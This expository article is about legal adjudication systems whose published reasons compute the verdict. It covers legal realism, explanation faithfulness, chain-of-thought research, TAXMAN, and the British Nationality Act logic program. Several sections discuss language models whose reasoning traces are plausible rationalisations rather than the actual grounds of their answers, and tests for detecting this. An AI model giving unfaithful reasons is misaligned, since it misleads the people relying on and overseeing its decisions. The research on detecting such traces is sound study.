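# Adjudication systems whose stated reasons are the decision procedure itself

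## Stated reasons, actual grounds, and how a machine can decide a case

In adjudication, someone with the authority to settle a dispute or claim decides it, usually giving reasons. For example, a court may decide whether a customer owes a bill, or an agency may decide whether a person qualifies for a benefit. Since the 1970s, researchers in law and computer science have built programs that handle legal questions by applying explicit rules or by comparing them with earlier cases. In some of these programs, the printed reasons are also the procedure that produces the result, so a reader who has the reasons and the published rule for applying them can work out the verdict by hand.

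Stated reasons are faithful if they describe what actually produced the decision, and plausible if a reader finds them convincing. Faithful reasons can still be bad reasons, and a judge's opinion or a language model's legal analysis can be plausible without being faithful.

### Why courts publish reasons

*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) examines whether explanations of AI systems can serve the functions that reasons serve in law. According to the paper, giving reasons serves the right to due process, and having to write them helps produce a better decision. Giving reasons also treats both the judge and the person judged as people who act for reasons, and it makes a ruling easier to accept, which supports the authority of whoever issued it. The paper puts most weight on restraint. A human who must justify a ruling to others is under social pressure, and the law uses that pressure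 to curb discretion.

The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), describes opinions as attempts to persuade. Judges write to convince the parties and the public that the answer is right, or at least that the court considered their arguments. On a court with several members, they also write to win colleagues' votes. Trial judges write to persuade the appeal court. In Pennsylvania, the rules require a trial judge to write an opinion only after someone appeals, and the opinion often ends by saying that the higher court should affirm the order. Volokh also describes staff attorneys who draft opinions for judges, working from the judge's result and rough outline and supplying the argument themselves.

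A stated reason can be persuasive even if it is not the actual reason for a decision. Suppose a judge disbelieves a witness because of the witness's manner, but writes that the testimony was inconsistent. The testimony may well have been inconsistent, and the ruling may be correct. But if the losing party appeals by explaining away the inconsistency, they are contesting something that played no part in their loss.

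The legal realists, a group of American lawyers of the 1920s and 1930s, charged that judges ordinarily reach a decision first and find reasons for it afterwards. Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas with eleven years on the bench, described his own practice in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929). He decided plain cases more or less offhand, by rule of thumb, but in hard ones he studied the material, brooded, and waited for a hunch. He then wrote the opinion to justify the hunch to himself and to get it past his critics. In one patent case, he recalled, he found for the inventor on a hunch and then wrote up the result so well that both sides accepted it. Jerome Frank, in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930), thought this was roughly true of all judges, since people in general start from a conclusion and look for premises to support it. He argued that logic is no safeguard because it does not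 supply the premises. A court had upheld a school board's refusal to hire a teacher who would not promise to stay out of a teachers' organisation, and Frank wrote an equally tidy syllogism for the opposite result. He also cited a study by a Professor Tulin of drunk drivers who had badly injured someone. Courts in some states held that this was assault with intent to kill and courts in others held that it was not, apparently because they disagreed about the meaning of intent. But the split followed the penalties for reckless driving. Courts in Georgia, where the penalty was light, stretched the assault statute, while courts in Iowa, where it was stiff, had no need to, so drivers in both states received about the same punishment.

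Hutcheson offers one judge's introspection, and he confines the hunch to difficult cases. Tulin's comparison is better evidence that something outside the opinions influenced the decisions, but it does not show that this was a hunch. A Georgia judge could have reasoned deliberately about adequate punishment and left that reasoning out of the opinion. Frank concedes in a note that legal rules help a judge to check a hunch and sometimes suggest one. He also allows that people who can find no acceptable argument for a conclusion will normally drop it. Stated reasons can therefore work as a veto even when they are not the source of the decision. A ruling is also not necessarily bad because the opinion omits its actual grounds. *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (Ralli, 2025) treats intuition as a skill that, in good hands, repeatedly leads to the right path.

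### The argument from parity

If judges write opinions this way, why ask more of a machine? Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overrate how transparent human decision-makers are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets the argument out in two premises before attacking it:

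1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

The realists' testimony supports the first premise, but the second looks weaker. Nobody can inspect a judge's actual grounds, but that is a limitation of judges, and it is hard to see why it should count against inspecting grounds where we can. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends a double standard, and specifies two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be held to the higher one.

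Volokh would judge the software by its output alone, so his version of the argument does not depend on comparing degrees of opacity. To test a program that writes legal briefs, he would hire ten lawyers to write ten briefs each, have the program write on the same issues, and ask ten retired judges which briefs persuade them most, without telling them who wrote what. He would test judicial opinions the same way. If a program regularly wins and is protected against hacking, he argues, courts should in principle accept it as a judge, even though its opinions do not stem from human judgment.

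This is a demanding test of plausibility, but it would not detect a program that chose its verdicts by some undisclosed method and then wrote an excellent opinion for each. Some litigants might not mind. *Don't Kill the Baby* (2024), a paper in favour of AI in arbitration, suggests that parties may well prefer legal reasoning to a black-box decision even when the reasoning does not reflect the judge's true motives.

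According to the parity argument, machine rationalisation is no worse than the human kind. That may be right, but it leaves open whether anyone could do without rationalisation, as the designs studied here attempt to do. Their builders want a published rule to compute the verdict from the published reasons alone. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) expresses a related hope, that computers able to reason in natural language could make legal reasoning more transparent and principled, when judgments are still open to the charge of being policy preferences presented as law. Frank's point about premises still applies, however, because somebody has to choose the rules and describe the facts before any program can run, and a hunch can influence both.

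### From a case to a verdict

The history begins with *Some Speculation About Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* (1970), by Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Thomas Headrick, a university administrator with a law degree. They complained that lawyers saw the computer as, at most, a storehouse to search by key word, and that nobody had tried to program complex legal reasoning. Their main model was Heuristic DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of an organic molecule from the masses of its fragments. DENDRAL used chemists' rules to narrow the possibilities to a class of molecules, generated the members of that class, predicted what further data each would give, and ranked those not ruled out. They thought a program could perhaps search the possible legal arguments in a case in a similar way.

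They worked through an example, *Boston Ice Co. v. Potter*. A customer had dropped Boston Ice for a rival company. Boston Ice bought the rival and resumed deliveries without telling him, and when he learned who his supplier was he refused to pay. A lawyer for the ice company has to find a line of rules running from these facts to a debt. Buchanan and Headrick split the work into four processes:

- linking facts through rules to the result the client wants;
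- recognising which facts matter;
- resolving conflicts between rules;
- finding analogies.

They pictured a legal rule simply as an if-then statement (if these facts, then those legal consequences), though they warned that rules rarely emerge so neatly in practice. When rules conflicted, the programs of the day mostly applied the first or strongest one that fitted. Work on analogy had got as far as the geometrical puzzles in intelligence tests.

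Their program was meant to serve as an advocate. The lawyer sets the goal, payment for the ice, and the program searches for a derivation, a chain of rule applications that leads from the facts to that conclusion. The realists described judges as working in the same order, starting from the conclusion. Explicit rules are therefore not enough to make reasons faithful, because a derivation can be flawless and still play no part in the decision if someone chose the conclusion first. An adjudicating program may start from the question of whether the customer owes the money, but it must be able to return "no", and it must apply the rules that hurt the ice company as well as those that help.

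The same dispute serves to explain the machinery. The rules below are simplified for illustration.

A *rule base* is a list of if-then rules in a formal language, and an *inference engine* is the general-purpose program that applies them. Suppose that under one rule, there is a contract if a supplier delivers goods and the customer uses them. Under a second rule, the customer owes the price if there is a contract and the customer has not paid. Someone first has to encode the law and the facts in these formal terms, such as "delivered", "used" and "not paid". The engine matches "delivered" and "used" to the first rule and adds "contract" to its list of established facts. It then matches "contract" and "not paid" to the second rule and adds "owes the price". If the first rule had an exception for customers who had earlier broken off dealings with the supplier, and this customer had done so,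 the supplier would lose, because no other rule leads to a contract.

A *case base* is a store of decided cases, each described by its facts and outcome. Buchanan and Headrick imagine a precedent in which a water company's delivery of water counted as an offer and the resident's use of it as an acceptance, although the two had never communicated. The ice case also involves delivery, use and no negotiation, but the water company had a network of pipes and a monopoly, while the ice customer had deliberately gone elsewhere. A program can list such similarities and differences mechanically once someone has encoded them, but it also needs a rule for when the similarities prevail to reach a verdict.

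A *solver* is a program that mechanically works out what follows from formal rules and facts. An inference engine is a solver in this sense, but many solvers can handle alternatives, sums of money and deadlines as well as if-then rules. A common method is to check whether a set of statements can all be true together. To find out whether the debt follows, the user adds the statement that the customer owes nothing. If the original statements can all be true together, but not with this one added, the debt follows.

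A *language model* is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. It can take the ice company's pleadings in ordinary English, with no encoding, and write a step-by-step analysis followed by a verdict. The analysis is called its *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. Usually no separate rule derives the verdict from the trace. The same model writes both, and the pleadings are still in its input when it writes the verdict, so the trace might show how the model reached the verdict or might be closer to Hutcheson's opinion in the patent case.

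### Five families of design

Researchers have combined these parts in five main ways. *AI and Law*, a history of the field by three of its participants (Rissland, Ashley and Loui), dates the first two to TAXMAN, a program on corporate tax, and HYPO, a program on trade secrets.

| Family | Origin | What the system records as the reason | What computes the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction from encoded statutes | 1977 (TAXMAN) | The derivation: the rules applied and the facts that met their conditions | An inference engine |
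| Comparison with precedents | 1984 (first report on HYPO) | The cited cases, with their likenesses to the new case and differences from it | In HYPO nothing, since it produced arguments and counterarguments; in some successors, a rule for weighing them |
| Official rules written as code | Agency systems by the mid-1990s; the name "rules as code" spread in the late 2010s | The code, and the values it worked out for the person concerned | The code, run on that person's data |
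| Language model joined to a solver | Early 2020s | The formal rules and facts, some or all of them the model's own translation, and what the solver derived from them | The solver |
| Verdict from a reasoning trace | Early 2020s | The trace | The language model, in the same run or in a second run that receives only the trace |

Most of these systems gave advice or generated arguments, and few issued decisions with legal force. HYPO generated points for each side, and CATO, one of its descendants, taught law students to do the same. A team at Imperial College London encoded part of the British Nationality Act and demonstrated uses that included finding conflicts and ambiguities in a statute during drafting. At the RAND Corporation, Donald Waterman and Mark Peterson built a program on the settlement of product liability claims. The systems closest to machine adjudication developed from rule-based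 work. Rissland and colleagues report that by the mid-1990s rule-based techniques were mature enough for working systems in government agencies, especially in the Netherlands and Australia. Even there, a program can calculate an entitlement while an official makes the decision.

Buchanan and Headrick had already speculated that if such programs came to matter, adapting law to the computer might bring demands to remove the law's ambiguities. They also thought fights over legislation might move from the legislature to programmers' offices.

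## What makes reasons faithful by construction

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, legal correctness and completeness, which people also want from reasons. Having one of these properties is weak evidence of having another.

### Four properties that come apart

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often conflate plausibility and faithfulness. They describe a system in which one component makes a prediction and another, trained on human-written explanations, generates text to accompany it. The training favours convincing text, and nothing ties that text to the prediction. In their worst case, a judge reads a prediction of reoffending and mistakes the convincing but unfaithful explanation beside it for the model's reasoning.

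They would exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also distrust tests of whether explanations help people with a task. They imagine a system that claims to highlight the words behind its answer, but highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong answers, yet none of the explanations would show how the system reached its answer.

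Faithful reasons can still be legally wrong. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, quotes a definition in which Camburu warns against confusing faithfulness with a sound argument for the right answer. Suppose the person who encoded the rules for the ice dispute forgot the exception for customers who had broken off dealings. The program would conclude that the customer owed a debt, and its derivation would show exactly how it reached that conclusion. The reasons would be wrong in law but entirely faithful, and the customer's lawyer could see from reading them that the exception was missing.

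A neural network can also reach the right legal outcomes on the wrong grounds, as Steging, Renooij and Verheij demonstrated in 2021. Suppose a benefit requires both a minimum age and a period of residence, and nearly every applicant in the training data who fails the age condition also fails the residence condition. A network that learned only the residence condition would decide nearly all of these cases correctly. However, it would wrongly approve an applicant who met the residence condition but was too young.

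Researchers sometimes confuse faithfulness with correctness. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include soundness (correct reasoning by the relevant standards) among their criteria for a faithful reasoning trace. They say it is not a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly, but shortly afterwards they call all their criteria jointly necessary. The first position is better. *Logic-LM* (2023) describes a system in which a language model translates a problem into logic and a solver answers it, with reasoning "guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct". But that condition is about correctness. If the model mistranslates the problem, the solver still derives its answer from the mistranslation, so the mistranslation is the true reason for the answer.

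Stated reasons can be real but incomplete. For example, a lender may tell an applicant that she was refused because of her high debts, when her short employment record also counted against her. Barez and colleagues say a faithful explanation should identify every causally important factor, though not every internal computation.

### Measuring faithfulness from outside

Nobody can directly observe whether a language model's reasoning trace is faithful. According to *SIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting unfaithful traces, researchers have to approximate faithfulness, for instance by planting a decisive cue that the trace does not mention or by having experts audit the trace.

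Researchers disagree about how to test whether an explanation is faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that the usual tests, which edit a model's input and watch its output, only measure whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other. A model that explains itself faithfully would pass, but so might one that produces its answers and its explanations by different internal processes.

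In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested seven faithfulness metrics on four kinds of task. They edited models so that two versions should give the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, one version should answer no because Berlin is, and the other no because London is. An explanation that fits one version is unfaithful to the other, so a good metric should prefer the explanation that fits the version being tested. All seven metrics often did no better than chance.

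In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic, but they instead measure whether explanations help predict a model's other answers. They gave a second model a question and the first model's answer, then asked it to predict the first model's answer to a slightly altered question, with and without the first model's explanation. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations closed between 11 and 37 per cent of the gap to perfect prediction. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. An explanation can help with prediction without having produced the decision. In principle, an observer who had worked out a model's habits could write explanations that scored perfectly.

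Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that two standard criteria, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank the same explanations in opposite order. Sufficiency depends on how much of the model's score remains if one keeps only the stated reason, and comprehensiveness depends on how much the score falls if one deletes only that reason.

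A credit model might add 50 points towards refusal if the applicant has high debts or missed payments (or both), and 40 points for a short time in the current job. An applicant with all three scores 90. Debt is the better explanation by sufficiency, because high debt alone would give 50 points and the short job alone only 40. But the job is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because deleting it takes away 40 points, whereas deleting the debt changes nothing, since the missed payments still trigger the 50. Shanklin and colleagues take such disagreements to mean that the general requirement of faithfulness leaves several choices open, which have to be justified by the setting.

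A designer can avoid some of these difficulties by changing how the system produces its answer. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a Python interpreter, which executes code, helps to generate the final answer. They report accuracy above 95 per cent on six datasets, so the approach need not reduce performance. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that designs like this make a prediction "more likely to be faithful by construction", but object that the people who build them mostly do not measure whether the prediction is faithful.

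### The definition

Let $x$ be the case file, meaning everything about the case that the system can read. A first step $g$ records reasons, $r = g(x)$. A second step $h$ turns those reasons into a verdict, $v = h(r)$. The system is faithful by construction if it meets two conditions:

1. It publishes both $r$ and $h$.
2. The verdict $v$ depends on $x$ only through $r$.

In the ice dispute, $x$ contains the invoices, letters and pleadings. The record $r$ might read "delivered, used, not paid, had not broken off dealings", and $h$ is the rule base plus the engine that applies it. Two customers with the same record get the same verdict, whatever else their files contain. A customer's surname or the tone of his letters can affect the verdict only by changing the record, where he can see the entry and dispute it.

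The second condition is about where the verdict comes from, so agreement between $v$ and $h(r)$ is not enough to satisfy it. An agency could let an opaque program decide its cases and then publish a record and a set of rules that happened to give the same answer every time. The equation would hold even though the published reasons had played no part in the decisions.

The closest match in research on language models comes from Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They picture information flowing from the prompt to the reasoning trace to the answer, and they treat any direct route from prompt to answer as a shortcut. They require three properties, which carry over to the notation above:

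- **Sufficiency:** $H(v \mid r)$ is low. This is the uncertainty about the verdict that remains once one knows the reasons.
- **Completeness:** $I(x; v \mid r)$ is close to zero. This is how much the file adds to one's knowledge of the verdict once one knows the reasons.
- **Necessity:** the verdict depends causally on the reasons.

If $h$ is deterministic, then $H(v \mid r) = 0$. The file cannot remove more uncertainty than there is, so $I(x; v \mid r) \leq H(v \mid r) = 0$, and completeness follows from sufficiency. But both also hold for the agency whose published reasons have no effect on its verdicts. Only necessity distinguishes that agency from one whose reasons determine its verdicts, and Jia and colleagues point out that nobody can establish necessity by reading transcripts. Testing it requires altering the reasons and checking whether the verdict changes.

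### The intervention test

The definition implies that replacing the record $r$ with another record $r'$, while keeping the file $x$, must produce the verdict $h(r')$. Replacing the file while keeping the record must leave the verdict unchanged.

In the ice case, a tester could delete "used" from the record and leave the file unchanged. Without use there is no contract, and therefore no debt, so the customer must win. If the system still finds that he owes the money, the verdict has some other source, perhaps the invoices in the file. The tester could then restore the record and substitute another customer's file. This time the original verdict must stand. Language models that write their reasons and verdict in one run often fail the first kind of test.

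The tester should compare the new verdict with $h(r')$, not just check whether it changed, because legal decisions often have two independent grounds. A court may hold that a claim is out of time, and that in any case there was no contract. Striking either ground leaves the claimant losing, as the court's reasons imply, even though both grounds are genuine. Barez and colleagues propose that an assertion is irrelevant if negating it leaves the answer the same, which is too strict for such cases.

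Requirements of this kind also appear in work on machines that act in the physical world. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) models a faithful policy as a chain in which each stage of reasoning takes only the previous stage as input. If the reasoning changes to favour a right turn, the trajectory must turn right, and the original observation must have no other way to restore the old course. This is stricter than the definition above, which lets $h$ return to any entry in the record at any point. Legal derivations often need to return to earlier entries, for example when an exception depends on a fact that an earlier rule has already used.

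Testing can refute the claim that a system is faithful by construction but cannot prove it, because nobody can try every record against every file. Proving it requires inspecting the program and confirming that the part that computes the verdict receives $r$ and nothing else about the case. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Their example is attention, a mechanism inside language models that weights parts of the input. Some researchers took these weights to be built-in explanations, but later work cast doubt on that. Reasoning that looks right is not enough either. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), which studies small models trained on artificial problems, notes that even a chain of steps that is consistent throughout could be a post-hoc explanation.

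### Hard examples

A system can meet both conditions and still give useless reasons. A tribunal could record "the claim fails" as its reason and publish a rule that a claim fails if the record says so. Or it could copy the entire file into the record and leave the whole decision to $h$. Useful reasons lie between these extremes.

**An openly recorded coin toss.** An official tosses a coin in public, records "heads", and applies a published rule that heads means the claimant wins. The step $g$ now depends on chance rather than the file, but the verdict still follows from the record alone. These reasons are faithful but bad, and the loser knows exactly what to object to. If the official tossed the coin in private and then wrote a careful opinion, the reasons could be plausible but would not be faithful.

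**A lookup table of all past cases** also qualifies. The record states that the new case matches entry 4,127, and the rule is to repeat that entry's outcome. But the table gives no outcome for a case that matches no entry, and it does not show which facts of entry 4,127 mattered. If the system uses the most similar entry when none matches, it must also publish how it measures similarity, because that measure is then part of $h$.

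A decision tree can be large and still let a claimant check her own answers by hand. If the tree has ten thousand endpoints and spreads its yes-or-no questions evenly, she answers at most 14 of them, because $2^{14} = 16{,}384$. Checking whether the tree treats similar people alike is much harder, because she has to read branches other than her own.

**A network that publishes all its weights.** This is the most awkward example because it meets both conditions. It in effect copies the file into the record: $r$ is the encoded input, $h$ is the network's arithmetic, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the calculation. To exclude it, we must also require that the entries in $r$ are statements a party could dispute ("the goods were delivered") and that a person can follow $h$ with reasonable effort. A system can meet this requirement to a greater or lesser degree, depending on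 the reader. If the network also writes an essay about its verdict, that essay is not part of $r$, and publishing the weights does not make the essay faithful.

Suppose a judge binds herself to a checklist of six items. She ticks those that the evidence satisfies, and the claimant wins with at least four ticks. Since she has read the whole file, she could ignore the count when she dislikes the result, which would violate the definition's second condition. A clerk who never sees the file could prevent this by working out the verdict from the ticks. But the judge could also pick a winner on a hunch, then tick whichever items produce that result. The clerk would not notice, and the intervention test would not detect it either, because removing the fourth tick would still reverse the verdict. The program that Buchanan and Headrick imagined for the ice company's lawyer also started from the result.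 The definition's most serious gap seems to be that it allows reasons to be chosen this way.

### Determinism, logs and imitations

Faithfulness is different from determinism, which means always giving the same verdict on the same file. A neural network with fixed weights can be deterministic even though nobody understands why it decides as it does, and a public coin toss is faithful without being deterministic.

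Logging does not make reasons faithful either. A log might record when the file arrived, which version of the program ran, and what reasons and verdict it produced. An auditor can use it to confirm that nobody rewrote the reasons afterwards. But if the reasons were a rationalisation when the system wrote them, the log preserves the rationalisation.

An imitation of the decision procedure is easier to mistake for the procedure itself. A builder trains a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to reproduce the outputs of an opaque one, and presents it as an explanation. *Fidelity* is the proportion of cases in which the two agree. At 95 per cent fidelity, five people in every hundred receive reasons that lead to the opposite of their verdict. The other 95 receive reasons that fit the verdict but did not produce it. Perfect fidelity would not solve this, because the opaque model would still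 produce the verdicts, as in the agency whose published reasons do not affect its decisions. Two quite different procedures can agree on every case, yet Jacovi and Goldberg find that researchers often assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, a perfect imitation would count as faithful.

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices, and that designers should build interpretable models instead. A decision tree built to explain an opaque model would become faithful by construction, with no change to its text, if the builder switched off the opaque model and let the tree decide.

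### What the definition leaves open

The definition places no condition on how $g$ chooses the record. Encoding mistakes, bias and hunches enter at this point. An agency could reduce the judge's temptation to fit the record to a preferred outcome by having one person record the facts without knowing what follows from them, but the definition does not require this.

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, built a system called REFLEX that has this gap. In one example, the question is which animal gives live birth, a giraffe or a spider. When they asked their language model about each animal separately, it answered yes both times, with more confidence about the spider. REFLEX arrives at a single answer as follows:

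1. It asks the model for statements that would support each possible answer, such as "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal".
2. It asks the model whether each statement is true and whether each inference holds, and records the answers with a confidence for each.
3. It repeats this for the supporting statements, and adds the negation of each statement, until it has a graph with more than 350 nodes on average.
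4. A solver then looks for the cheapest way to remove the contradictions. Reversing a statement costs as much as the model's confidence in it, and breaking an inference costs as much as the confidence in that inference.

In the example, the solver reversed the statement about spiders, and the answer was the giraffe. Across three datasets, REFLEX raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points without reducing accuracy.

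The solver gets the answer from the graph alone, so the graph, with its confidences, plays the role of $r$. But the graph doesn't explain why the language model was so confident about spiders. Kassner and colleagues describe the resulting chains of reasoning as faithful and attribute them to the overall system, meaning the model and the solver together. The claim is fair on that reading, but it implies nothing about what happens inside the language model.

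REFLEX also illustrates a second gap, between the full reasons and the part people read. Few readers will work through 350 nodes, and those shown only the statements about giraffes and mammals are reading an excerpt. The same problem arises whenever an agency shortens or paraphrases $r$ for the parties. If two records that lead to different verdicts can produce the same summary, nobody can work out the verdict from that summary. But a summary that reveals the verdict can still be inadequate, since a letter that says only "you lose" does so without giving any reasons.

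Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They argue that an interpretation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will differ from what the model did on some inputs. This argument applies to a summary of $r$ but not to $r$ itself, because the system computes the verdict from $r$.

Lenders in the United States already face this problem. When they refuse credit, the law requires them to send the applicant a notice of the "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues examine a bank's proposed procedure, which chooses the reasons for a notice of fixed length by estimating how much each factor contributed. Even if the lender used a points system that anyone could check, a short notice would have to omit something, and in the example of the debts and the short job, two reasonable criteria would lead to different omissions. The lender could avoid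 the choice by sending the full points calculation with the notice.

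## Deciding by deduction from encoded statutes

A legal expert system uses a rule base and an inference engine to answer questions in one area of law. Many such systems work backwards from the question instead of forwards from the facts. To find out whether the ice company's customer owes the price, the program searches for a rule with that conclusion and turns each of the rule's conditions into a smaller question. It answers these from other rules or stored facts, and prompts the user if it has neither. If a rule fails, the program tries the next one with the same conclusion, and it returns "no" when none are left.

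When the search succeeds, the program has a derivation, which contains much of what a judicial opinion contains: the question, the governing rule, the facts that satisfy it and the result. The program reached its verdict by finding this derivation, so it only has to print it, whereas a judge who has decided a case still has to write the opinion. In the definition's notation, the derivation leads from the encoded facts $r$ to the verdict $h(r)$.

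### TAXMAN

TAXMAN, which L. Thorne McCarty described in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1977, analysed the tax treatment of corporate transactions. In *Some Requirements for a Computer-Based Legal Consultant*, McCarty argued that corporate tax, though unusually complex for lawyers, is easier for a program than the assault and contract cases that law students meet in their first year. Those cases seem simple because students already know how people get hurt and what people mean by their words, but a program lacks this knowledge. Corporate law deals with artificial concepts such as shares, dividends and transfers, and commercial pressure has made the rules about them fairly precise.

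TAXMAN described a case at three levels. The middle level held the basic facts, such as a corporation issuing securities, transferring property or paying a dividend. At the lower level, the program could expand a security into its component rights, so that a share of common stock became a set of rights to the company's earnings, assets and control. The upper level held the statutory rules, which classify a transaction as taxable or nontaxable, or a payment as a dividend or a redemption of stock. The program stored the facts as a network of objects joined by labelled links such as "owns" and "issued". It represented a legal category as a pattern of these links and applied the law by searching the network for that pattern.

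Corporate reorganisations were the main subject of the 1977 program. When one company takes over another by exchanging shares, US law lets the shareholders put off paying tax if the exchange fits one of several statutory types. Stripped of its refinements, the definition of type B is:

```
The exchange is a type B reorganisation if
    company A acquires shares in company B, and
    A pays for them solely with its own voting stock, and
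    A controls B immediately afterwards.
```

"Control" is defined separately and requires at least 80 per cent of the votes and 80 per cent of any non-voting shares. Suppose company B has 1,000 shares, all with votes, and company A ends up with 850. A then has 85 per cent, so the third condition holds. If A had paid even a small amount in cash, the classification would have failed because of the word "solely".

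McCarty concluded from the early work that an expert system for this area was feasible, because he could represent the facts and rules in a manageable way. His 1980 paper does not report how many cases the program classified correctly. A message from the project, *judicial expert systems* (1984), describes the work as theoretical and disclaims any plan to build a large practical system for lawyers. Other people wrote similar tax programs, and Kluwer International Tax Blog's *The Marriage of Artificial Intelligence and Tax Law* (2019) lists several, including Dean Schlobohm's Tax Advisor.

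A matcher of this kind passes the intervention test easily. If a tester changes 850 shares to 790 in the record, the control requirement is no longer met and the classification fails, regardless of the contracts in the file. But a person had to read those contracts before the program could apply "solely". If A paid in shares in March and sent the same sellers a cheque in April, that person had to decide whether the cheque was part of the price.

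### A dividend paid in shares

This approach needs a definition to match against, and McCarty thought that many of the most important legal rules lack one. Lawyers call such rules open-textured, meaning that nobody has settled in advance how they apply to unforeseen cases. In TAXMAN II, he tried to model how a concept changes as lawyers argue over it, using Supreme Court cases from the 1920s and 1930s about what counts as taxable income.

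His main illustration was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eisner v. Macomber* (1920). Myrtle Macomber owned 2,200 shares in Standard Oil of California and received 1,100 more when the company gave shareholders one new share for every two they held. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the government attributed 198.77 of the new shares to profits made since March 1913 and taxed her on their face value of $19,877. She paid under protest and sued. The Court held, five to four, that the new shares were not income, so Congress could not tax them as income without apportioning the tax among the states by population.

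A pattern for "income" could produce either result. The new shares are income if the pattern covers anything of value that a company distributes to a shareholder, but not if it covers only gains that the shareholder has separated from her investment. The Court said to decide each case by "truth and substance", which supplies no pattern to match against the facts.

McCarty proposed to represent such a concept by a prototype, which is a clear instance, and a sequence of deformations, which are changes that lead from the prototype to other cases. The opinions in *Macomber* fit this description quite well. Justice Brandeis, dissenting, compared the new shares with a cash dividend that the shareholder uses to buy new shares in the same company. Cash dividends are taxable, and he saw no real difference if the company skips the cash and issues the shares directly. The majority stressed that a shareholder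 has no individual claim to the profits a company keeps. On this view, Macomber's additional certificates left her with the same fraction of the company, so she was like someone whose shares have gained value while the company kept its earnings, which is not a taxable event.

Each argument moves in small steps from a case everyone accepts to the same disputed case, but the two reach opposite answers. This explains the justices' disagreement better than a fixed pattern can. However, McCarty's 1980 account contains no rule for choosing between two such sequences. Under the definition, a system that only builds both arguments has no $h$, so it issues no verdict that its reasons could be faithful to. Not all legal arguments take this form, either. Justice Holmes, who also dissented, agreed that on sound principles the shares were not income, but he thought most people who voted for the income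 tax amendment would have supposed that it settled such questions.

McCarty did not fully implement the theory at the time because the available programming languages were not expressive enough and he had not defined a prototype precisely enough for a program to use. A working reconstruction of the *Macomber* arguments appeared only in the 1990s.

### The British Nationality Act program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how a team of computer scientists at Imperial College translated much of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules. The Act mostly defines its terms. It suited the team because it was largely self-contained and, in the summer of 1983, there were no court decisions on it to take into account.

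Under section 1(1), a child born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country. In readable form, the program's rules for this are:

```
X acquires citizenship on day D under section 1(1) if
    X was born in the United Kingdom, and
    D is X's date of birth, and
    D is not before 1 January 1983, and
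    X had a qualifying parent on day D.
```

X had a qualifying parent on day D if
    P is a parent of X, and
    P was a British citizen on day D.

X had a qualifying parent on day D if
    P is a parent of X, and
    P was settled in the United Kingdom on day D.
```

The capital letters are blanks that the program fills in. Prolog expresses "or" with separate rules, which is why there are two for a qualifying parent. Under a further rule, someone who has acquired citizenship still has it at a later date if they are alive and have not lost it in the meantime.

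The article works through the case of a boy called Peter. The user asks whether he was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program asks for his date of birth, which is 3 May 1983, and whether he was born in the United Kingdom, which he was. Then it asks who his father is. A user who cannot see the relevance of this can type "why". Slightly reworded, the program's answer is:

```
If X is Peter's father, X is a parent of Peter.

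If X is a parent of Peter and was a British citizen on 3 May 1983,
    Peter had a qualifying parent on that day.

Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, when the Act was in force, so if he had a qualifying parent, he acquired citizenship that day under section 1(1).

Peter was alive on 16 January 1984, so if he acquired citizenship
on 3 May 1983 and did not lose it before that date,
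    he was a British citizen on 16 January 1984.
```

This is the chain of rules that the program is trying to complete, starting from the question it has just asked and ending with the one the user asked. The user replies that the father is William, and then answers a series of questions about him. The full derivation is:

1. On 31 December 1982, William was a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies (the older form of citizenship) and had the right to live in the United Kingdom.
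2. Nothing shows that he falls under the exception in section 11(2), so he became a British citizen on 1 January 1983 under section 11(1).
3. He was alive on 3 May 1983 and nothing shows that he had lost his citizenship, so he was a British citizen on that day.
4. He is Peter's father, so Peter had a qualifying parent on that day.
5. Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, so he acquired British citizenship under section 1(1).
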